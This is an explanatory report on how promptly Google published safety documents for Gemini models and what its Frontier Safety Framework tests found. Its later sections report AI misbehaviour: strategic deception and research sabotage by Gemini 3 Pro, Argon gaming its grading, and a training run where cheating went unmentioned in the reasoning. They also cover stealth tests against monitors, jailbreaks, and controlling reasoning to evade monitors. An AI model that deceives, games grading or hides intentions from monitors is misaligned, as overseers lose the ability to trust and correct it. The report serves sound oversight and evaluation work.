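A release date shows when a company let others use a model, which may be months after the model first worked. Google was using 3.5 Pro internally in May 2026, but the model isn't in the table. Anthropic also had Mythos before the public did. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.2 internally at least ten days before releasing it, so the end of Google's lead in December 2025 reflects OpenAI's timing as well as its research. If every company published when it finished training each model, the order of the leaders might look different.

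Past release intervals didn't predict Gemini 4's timing well either. In July 2026, 9to5Google (2026) expected it in November or December, based on earlier releases. Pichai had just told investors that Google was training Gemini 4 and that the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models". But the first partners had Argon by the end of September.

A model can also be available to some users but not others. When Google opened Carbon to the public on 10 November, using it in the Gemini app required the Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the United States. Keverenge noted that Google had given no date for adding it to the cheaper plans.

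## Did Google publish safety documents when it released the models?

Since August 2025, Google has published a model card by the release date of nearly every main Gemini model. The main exception is Gemini 4 Argon, which selected partners had for 13 days before Google published its safety report of more than 90 pages. Google was less reliable before August 2025. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a six-page model card. Critics accused it of breaking promises it had made to the US government and at a summit in Seoul. Neither promise set a deadline, so the delay went against their purpose more clearly than their wording.

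### What Google had promised

In July 2023, Google and other AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". This applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Each report should cover the model's safety tests, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Companies could leave out details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

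Google made similar promises twice more. In October 2023, it committed to a G7 code of conduct that also calls for public reports on advanced systems (Nolan and Kahn, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025). The third set of promises came out of a summit in Seoul and is dated 21 May 2024 (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

Google and 15 other organizations signed the Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. They promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Three numbered paragraphs matter for what followed:

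- Paragraph I commits companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it.
- Paragraph VII promises "public transparency" about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
- Paragraph VIII commits them to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments help to assess the risks.

The Seoul commitments cover more models than the White House commitments because they include models that match the most advanced systems, not just those that surpass them.

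Neither text sets a deadline for publishing a report on a new model. The Seoul signatories did each agree to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and Google met that deadline. Google DeepMind's safety page dates the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework to 17 May 2024 and the second to 4 February 2025, shortly before the summit.

### How long each document took

The table shows when people outside Google first got access to each model and when Google first published a document about that model's safety. Most of the document dates come from *Model cards*, a list on Google DeepMind's website.

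| Model | First outside access | First safety document | Lag in days | Type and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 6 Dec 2023 | 6 Dec 2023 | 0 | Technical report |
| 1.5 Pro | 15 Feb 2024 | Undated in the list | Unclear | Technical report |
| 2.0 Flash | 11 Dec 2024 | By 15 Apr 2025 | At most 125 | Model card |
| 2.0 Pro | 5 Feb 2025 | None listed | None | None |
| 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | By 17 Apr 2025 | About 23 | Model card, 6 pages |
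| 2.5 Deep Think | 1 Aug 2025 (subscribers) | 1 Aug 2025 | 0 | Model card, at least 10 pages |
| 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 0 | Model card and separate safety report |
| 3 Flash | 17 Dec 2025 | 17 Dec 2025 | 0 | Model card |
| 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 19 Feb 2026 | 0 | Model card |
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 | Model card |
| 3.6 Flash | 21 Jul 2026 | 21 Jul 2026 | 0 | Model card |
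| 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 13 Aug 2026 | 0 | Model card |
| 3.8 Flash | 2 Sep 2026 | 2 Sep 2026 | 0 | Model card |
| 4 Argon | 30 Sep 2026 | 13 Oct 2026 | 13 | Model card and safety report of more than 90 pages |

Google's list gives the date each model card was last updated, which may be later than the date it was first published. The cards from Gemini 3 Pro onwards were last updated on release day, so they must have been published by then, and their lags of zero days are correct. The lag for 2.0 Flash is an upper limit, and the real one may have been much shorter.

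Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card. According to a footnote in the list, this is because Google released it only as an experimental model. Google did test the model for severe risks, and months later the company included some of the results in the card for 2.5 Pro for comparison.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released 2.5 Pro as an experimental model with a table of benchmark scores but no safety document. The omission stood out because Google had been among the first to promote model cards, in a 2019 research paper.

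On 2 April, eight days after the release, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model beforehand and that a report was "forthcoming". When Nolan and Kahn published their article a week later, Google still had not published a model card. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told them that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards.

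Google had published the six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by 17 April, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Kevin Bankston, a senior adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and saw it as a sign of a "race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He said it lacked the results of important tests, such as attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons.

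Bankston could think of two explanations. Google might have released its most powerful model before finishing the safety tests, and might still not have finished them. Or it might have finished them but had a new policy of withholding the results until every Google user had the model.

An expanded card from 9 May, 45 days after the release, filled some of the gaps. It had at least ten pages and included a section on severe risks, where Google disclosed that the model had set off an early warning for cyberattacks. The card also described a policy close to Bankston's second guess, under which Google would publish one detailed technical report per model family. The next report would come after Google made the 2.5 series generally available.

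That policy was risky because Google doesn't make every model generally available. Gemini 3 Pro never reached that stage, so under the same rule Google might never have had to publish its technical report.

Google published the longer report on Gemini 2.5 in June, about three months after the public could first use the model. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, writes that the report appeared months after the full version of the model, which is too harsh because the stable version came out on 17 June.

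### Do Google's replies hold up?

Google's Tulsee Doshi told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because it was an "experimental" release, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. But the White House commitments cover public releases and make no exception for experimental ones. Anyone could use 2.5 Pro, and by mid-April Google was offering it widely to American college students.

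Google might have argued instead that the model was out of scope because it trailed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at repairing software and so was not clearly ahead overall. That argument would have been awkward after Google had celebrated the model's first place on LMArena. Nolan and Kahn judged the model almost certainly in scope.

Google updated both the model and the card in May without apparent difficulty. This weakens the otherwise reasonable argument for waiting to publish a card, which is that developers change experimental models often and a card would soon be out of date.

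The second defence, that testing came before the release, addresses Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, which requires testing before deployment, but the critics wanted Google to publish the results. The statement was also narrower than it sounds, because the spokesperson mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which at Google are mainly routine checks for harmful content. Google lists its tests for severe risks separately in the May card.

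That card also gives no dates for the severe-risk tests. Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Without dates, readers can't tell whether Google released 2.5 Pro based on the older model's results and tested the new one afterwards, as Bankston suspected, or finished all the tests in time and was slow to write them up.

Google also told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". This was defensible on timing, because the White House text requires a report but sets no date for it, and the Seoul signatories set a deadline where they wanted one. Read literally, the commitment could still be met after 25 March, and Google did later publish a report.

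Such a reading defeats the purpose. The companies had acknowledged at the White House that "users should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use. Google gave no such information to people who used 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks. The introduction to the same document also treats publishing test results as part of making products safe "before introducing them to the public", though this is a general principle and not one of the numbered commitments.

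Google had a weaker case on paragraph VIII, which covers outside testers. In April, Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. The May card mentioned outside testers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but reported only Google's own results on those risks. On 29 August, 157 days after the release, Google confirmed that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5.

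### The parliamentarians' letter

Google confirmed this because of an open letter published the same day. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI. Its volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign the letter.

Sixty parliamentarians had signed the letter when it came out, and the group's website now lists 63. The list includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as Westminster. TIME reported that the signatories came from several parties and included Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

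They rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to do three things:

1. Define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model.
2. Publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
3. State for each model which governments and other outsiders tested it, and exactly when.

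The letter slightly overstates Google's delay in publishing the model card, which came about three weeks after the release, not a month. Its central point about paragraph VIII was fair. Google told Nolan that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", but it gave no dates for the tests.

### What Google did next

Google had already begun to publish model cards sooner when the letter appeared, so the letter can't have contributed to the change, though the spring's criticism may have. Its card for 2.5 Deep Think is dated 1 August 2025, the day subscribers got the new mode and four weeks before the letter. Selected users had been trying an experimental version of the mode since June, without a card.

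For Gemini 3 Pro, in November, Google published a model card and a separate report on severe risks. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the separate report as accompanying the launch and names outsiders who examined the model, including the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. That largely meets the parliamentarians' third request, though the *Progress Report* doesn't state when the tests took place.

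Google published model cards for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro on the day it released them, although both were previews. In practice, it had stopped waiting for a finished release before publishing a card, which was the subject of the first request.

Google also published the model cards for its 2026 Flash models on time, but even a timely card can lack detail. On its safety page, Google DeepMind says that model cards summarize the full results in its safety reports. In late July 2026, the page still listed only one safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro, although Google had by then released 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. Publishing one report per family is easier to defend for 3.1 Pro, which Google built on 3 Pro, than for a model with a new base.

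Bankston had warned in April 2025 that if Google published full results only once per family, it might publish none for versions tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Google has since released cybersecurity versions of 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Its list has no separate card for either, or for the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, though the cards of the related models may cover them.

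### Thirteen days with Argon

The cyber defenders who got Argon on 30 September 2026 used a version without cyber guardrails. Google said at the time that internal and external teams had already tried to break the safeguards planned for the public version (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access.

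Google published the detailed evidence on 13 October, the day it opened Argon more widely. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach in a post the same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

This delay is much easier to defend than the one in 2025. The White House promise concerns public releases, and giving a group of vetted organizations access isn't a public release. Paragraph VII also allows a company to withhold details that would increase risk, and an early account of how well Argon attacks software could have helped criminals before defenders had fixed the flaws.

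However, the partners had the less restricted version, and choosing the wrong ones could have had serious consequences. For two weeks, outsiders had only Google's assurances about how it had tested the model. Google could have published a short model card on 30 September, without the sensitive cybersecurity results, with little downside.

Carbon seems to have followed the same pattern. Partners got it on 28 October 2026, and a version of Google's list that included a card dated 5 November still had none for Carbon.

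### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's record in early 2025 was also mixed. It published the safety document for Deep Research, an agent that writes long reports, weeks after releasing the agent. In April, it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published safety tests. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a full safety report.

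OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which is worse than publishing one late, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-4.1 was much further from the frontier. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's for 2.5 Pro and drew similar criticism.

Anthropic has generally published its safety documents, which it calls system cards, when it releases its models. It published a long one with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and has done the same for its later flagship models. At the time of the 2.5 Pro dispute, Google was slower to publish than Anthropic, and slower with 2.5 Pro, its most important model, than OpenAI was with o3.

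### What the law now requires

The White House commitments were meant to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The text doesn't specify whether a state or foreign law counts, but several such laws now address similar issues.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a deadline, which the earlier promises did not. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, such as Google, must also summarize in the report their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outsiders took part in it. A model card can serve as the report. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

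Under SB 53, a repeat of the 2.5 Pro delay could be illegal. Argon is a harder case because the law treats a model as deployed when its developer gives it to a third party to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google's partners were using Argon for real security work, but Google was also collecting their feedback. If Argon's training exceeded the threshold, a lawyer could argue for a deadline of either 30 September or 13 October.

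Under the European Union's rules, regulators learn more than the public does. Google has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a safety and security report by the time it puts the model on the market. It must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

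New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

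## What did Google's safety tests find, and how far can they be trusted?

Google's tests found that Gemini models were getting closer to being able to help someone cause severe harm. The 2.5 models and Gemini 3 Pro triggered early warnings, mainly for cyberattacks, but Google concluded that none of them had reached a dangerous level. In October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that a model, Gemini 4 Argon, had reached that level for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and relied on safeguards instead. The tests are good evidence of the trend but weaker evidence of how much danger remains, because Google sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results.

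### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, the current one. Applied to cyberattacks, the process has six steps:

1. Google works out a threat model, an account of how a model could contribute to severe harm. Its researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. With specialists, they estimated what each stage had cost and how much of it AI could take over.
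2. Google defines the CCL as the minimum a model must be able to do to cause that harm. A model reaches the cyber CCL if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.
3. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the CCL. It doesn't fully test every version of a model, so it needs a warning before a later version gets there.
4. Google tests the model before its first release outside the company, and again if a later version is meaningfully more capable. It can skip the full assessment for a small, private release that it considers low-risk.
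5. Specialists judge whether the model has reached the CCL. If they can't rule it out, Google adds safeguards accordingly.
6. The safeguards may include training the model to refuse, monitoring for misuse, verifying users and protecting the parameters from theft. For a model at a CCL, Google also writes a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body has to agree before the release.

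The cost estimates in the first step help Google interpret its test results. If stage *s* of an attack costs *c<sub>s</sub>* and a model can automate a share *a<sub>s</sub>* of it, the attacker saves

$$\frac{\sum_s a_s c_s}{\sum_s c_s}$$

Suppose an attack costs $100,000, with $70,000 spent on finding a way in and $30,000 on everything afterwards. A model that automates a tenth of the first stage and half of the second saves $22,000, or 22%. So a model can be very good at one stage and still make the whole attack only slightly cheaper.

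Two of the rules give Google a lot of discretion. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the CCL, Google may move the threshold. And when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that another company's public model is just as capable and less well protected. That is reasonable for a single decision, since a criminal could use the other model. But if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' weak safeguards to justify its own.

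### Four versions in two years

Google introduced the CCLs with version 1.0 in May 2024 and revised them in version 2.0 in February 2025. By July 2025, it was also classifying models by "instrumental reasoning", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' tests. Instrumental reasoning covers how well a model understands its own situation and can get around supervision.

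Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), released that September, added a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google also began to assess how much harm a model was likely to add in the real world, having previously focused mainly on what the model could do.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, has these CCLs:

| Area | What a model at the CCL can do | Recommended security level |
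|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding severe expected harm | 2+ |
| AI research: acceleration | Speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate | 3 |
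| AI research: automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

The security levels describe how well a company should protect a model's parameters, and follow a scale from the research organization RAND. Google added Level 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for risks of "significant but not severe" harm. One TCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities a model would need to escape human control. A model that reaches a TCL needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, but no safety case.

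The stealth TCL used to be a CCL. Under version 3.0, the first instrumental reasoning CCL applied to a model stealthy and aware enough that Google could not rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Google defines the new TCL in almost the same words, so a model that would once have reached a critical level now reaches only a tracked one. However, Google had called the old CCL exploratory and had no explicit rule for accepting the risk. It now has such a rule, and it must periodically assess any model at the TCL, including how Google's own staff use it.

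### Cyberattacks

Most of the published results come from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which also covers the earlier 2.5 models. The table shows how the warnings developed in the two areas where Google found the most risk.

| Model | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro | Below the alert threshold | Alert threshold reached |
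| 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached; CCL ruled out after further analysis | Alert threshold reached |
| 3 Pro | Below the alert threshold, under new rules | Alert threshold reached |
| 4 Argon | Biological CCL not ruled out | CCL not ruled out |

Google's main cyber test has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard enough for an experienced professional. Each covers a single skill, such as writing code that exploits a known flaw. The model can run commands and search the web. The Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. In two of those 11, it found a shortcut the designers hadn't intended. Google's specialists counted both because they thought the model could probably have solved them the intended way.

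Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. This is sensible, since an attacker can also keep trying. But the number of attempts varied between models, so some of the increase from six to 11 could come from extra attempts.

Google had expected these challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 harder ones, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro couldn't finish any of them. Google used this result, which it called preliminary, to conclude that the model was still below the CCL.

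A score of zero out of 13 challenges doesn't show how far the model fell short. If the challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model able to complete a fifth of them would score zero about 5% of the time. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro struggled with hard tasks, although it was faster than people at some well-defined ones.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, according to its model card, which ConductAtlas quotes. Less than eight months later, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCL. Google says Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

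For Argon, the quality of the safeguards therefore matters more than the capability score. Google's safety report examines whether the safeguards cover dangerous requests and whether users can bypass them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions. Defenders in the Fairwind Program had a version without the cyber safeguards, so in that program Google depended on choosing its partners well.

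### Biological weapons and a change of ruler

In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical capability level (CCL), but ruled this out after further analysis. Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold.

The newer model knew at least as much as Deep Think. On LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology research, it did notably better at planning the cloning of DNA. On questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, the difference was not statistically significant. But between the two releases, Google had switched to version 3.0 of its safety framework, under which it measured the risk differently.

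Google justified the change by calling the new framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Multiple-choice questions test knowledge that an attacker needs, but an attacker also needs equipment and practical skill. So Google had experts work through detailed scenarios and compare the model's help with what someone could find on the web. The main benefit of using Gemini 3 Pro was saving time. Its answers were mostly accurate, but they were seldom new and lacked the detail that an attacker with few resources would need.

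Outside testers came to a similar conclusion about chemical and biological risks. The model might save time for people with technical training, but it was of little use to people with less, and sometimes made things worse. Other outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, and found its answers too incomplete to help much.

Google also considered early results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which randomly assigned novices to do laboratory work with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. Google found no evidence in these results that the models gave a dangerous level of help. This kind of trial is closer to the real risk than any exam, but this one used an older Gemini model.

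The objection is that Google changed its threshold after one model had crossed it and shortly before releasing a stronger one. A threshold is most useful when a company sets it before seeing the results. Google could have shown how much difference the change made by scoring both models under both the old and new rules. Without those four results, outsiders can't tell how much of the change was better measurement and how much was a more lenient limit.

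Google's reason is still plausible. Google had cleared Deep Think after closer study, which suggests that the old alarm was too sensitive, and it kept the safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro even though the new rules didn't require them. The new standard can also still flag a model, since Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the biological CCL.

OpenAI had taken a similar precaution much earlier. It treated GPT-5, released in August 2025, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025 edition). The two companies define their levels differently, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 was as dangerous as Argon.

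### Manipulation

To test for harmful manipulation, Google ran an experiment with 610 people in the United Kingdom. Some talked to a Gemini model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Google measured how much people's opinions changed and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

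The models changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro did not change them significantly more than 2.5 Pro. In separate tests, 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often, even when it was only told to help the user reach a decision. Google found no sign that this made it more effective.

The experiment provides little evidence about the worst cases. Signing a petition is a small step, while the CCL concerns high-stakes decisions, and a real manipulator might have weeks to work on someone rather than one conversation. Google describes its research in this area as early-stage.

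### AI research

Google tests research ability with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks that take people several hours each. It left out two that need the internet and gave Gemini 3 Pro 16 two-hour attempts at each of the rest. The model scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on two of the five tasks and about the same on the other three. Its overall score was still far below the alert threshold.

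The acceleration CCL depends on whether Google has used a model to speed up AI progress, which no benchmark can measure directly. Google reasoned that Gemini 3 Pro was unlikely to have sped up progress because its scores were so low. For Argon, Google also looked at its own research and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

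That sounds more modest than Kavukcuoglu's claim that recursive self-improvement explains Gemini's recovery. Both accounts could be true if AI agents speed up only part of the work. For example, if they do a fifth of it ten times as fast, the whole project still takes 82% as long as before. Only Google has the records needed to check this.

### Deception and hidden reasoning

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Google tests whether Gemini could do this without anyone noticing. In one test, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many requests as possible while following certain rules. It can work faster by breaking them, but another system occasionally checks on it. A high score requires breaking the rules without getting caught.

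Gemini 3 Pro passed one of four such stealth tests. It also passed three of 11 tests of situational awareness, which included noticing and changing a setting that limited the length of its answers. Google concluded that the model was not capable enough to seriously undermine human control.

The Future of Life Institute noted in its July 2025 comparison that these tests measure what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do. Outside testers who examined Gemini 3 Pro's inclinations found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". They also found it better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage.

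Google accepted that such deception could occasionally affect users, but argued that the model was too poor at stealth to cause severe harm. That argument was fair for Gemini 3 Pro, but it won't apply to a later model that is just as prone to deception and better at stealth.

Google found that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. But it also found that the model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, according to Dragan and Popa.

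Google also disclosed what happened when it accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. Developers want to be able to read that reasoning because it can reveal that a model is cheating. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also fell on what the model wrote while thinking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Argon's safety report:

| Measure | Change during training |
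|---|---|
| Terms related to cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. If the number of cheating attempts rose in line with the signs of cheating, from 100 to 126, the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. The penalty probably caused this increase, because in a similar run where it did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

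The run was small, and Google did not use it to build any released model, but it is useful evidence for Google's practice of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. Google made exceptions when training Gemini 3 Pro, penalizing long reasoning and letting other rewards depend on the reasoning in a few minor cases. It then checked whether people could still follow the model's reasoning and rated 99.98% of the samples comprehensible. However, the accidental run showed that readable reasoning can still leave out the important part.

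### Can outsiders rely on the results?

Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes the findings of outside testers without naming them. A commenter on Zvi's review of the model's safety documents objected that readers couldn't tell whether the testers were reputable. The commenter argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day, even if their full reports took longer.

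Google's launch post for the model did name four of the groups, including the UK AI Security Institute. This partly answers the objection, though readers still can't match each finding in the report to a tester. But there are signs that the testing was really independent, because the testers chose their own methods and Google published results that did not flatter its model, including the finding about deception.

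A more serious weakness is that the outside testers used an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google also used an earlier version for its own stealth tests and its full set of weapons tests, though it ran the cyber, manipulation and AI research tests on the final one. Google said the final version was not materially more capable, and that the results of a limited set of extra weapons tests gave it no reason to repeat the rest. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that Anthropic, by contrast, ran its final rounds of safety tests on the version it released.

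Google's reply is convincing for knowledge of chemistry or skill at hacking, because general benchmarks would probably show a large gain in either. It is less convincing for deception, because a little extra post-training can change how a model behaves without making it more capable, and a check for new capabilities could miss that change.

The hardest criticism to answer is that Google judges the safety of its own models. It chooses the threat models, the thresholds and most of the tests, and it decides whether the model has passed and whether the safeguards are good enough. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which covers the Gemini 3 Pro report, argues that readers of such documents can only partly trace a company's conclusions back to the evidence.

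There are good reasons for some of this. Google knows its models best, and publishing every question and answer about weapons would help people who want to do harm. Google's decision on Argon also suggests that it wasn't only looking for a clean result. The decision went against its commercial interest, because a model that may have reached a CCL needs more safeguards and a safety case.

Even honest testers can miss things. Google's framework warns that attackers may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than a company puts into testing them. Tests also can't find abilities that nobody has thought to measure. In October 2026, Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and better at it than any newer model. This ability could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. Nobody had noticed it when Google released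 the model in February, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.
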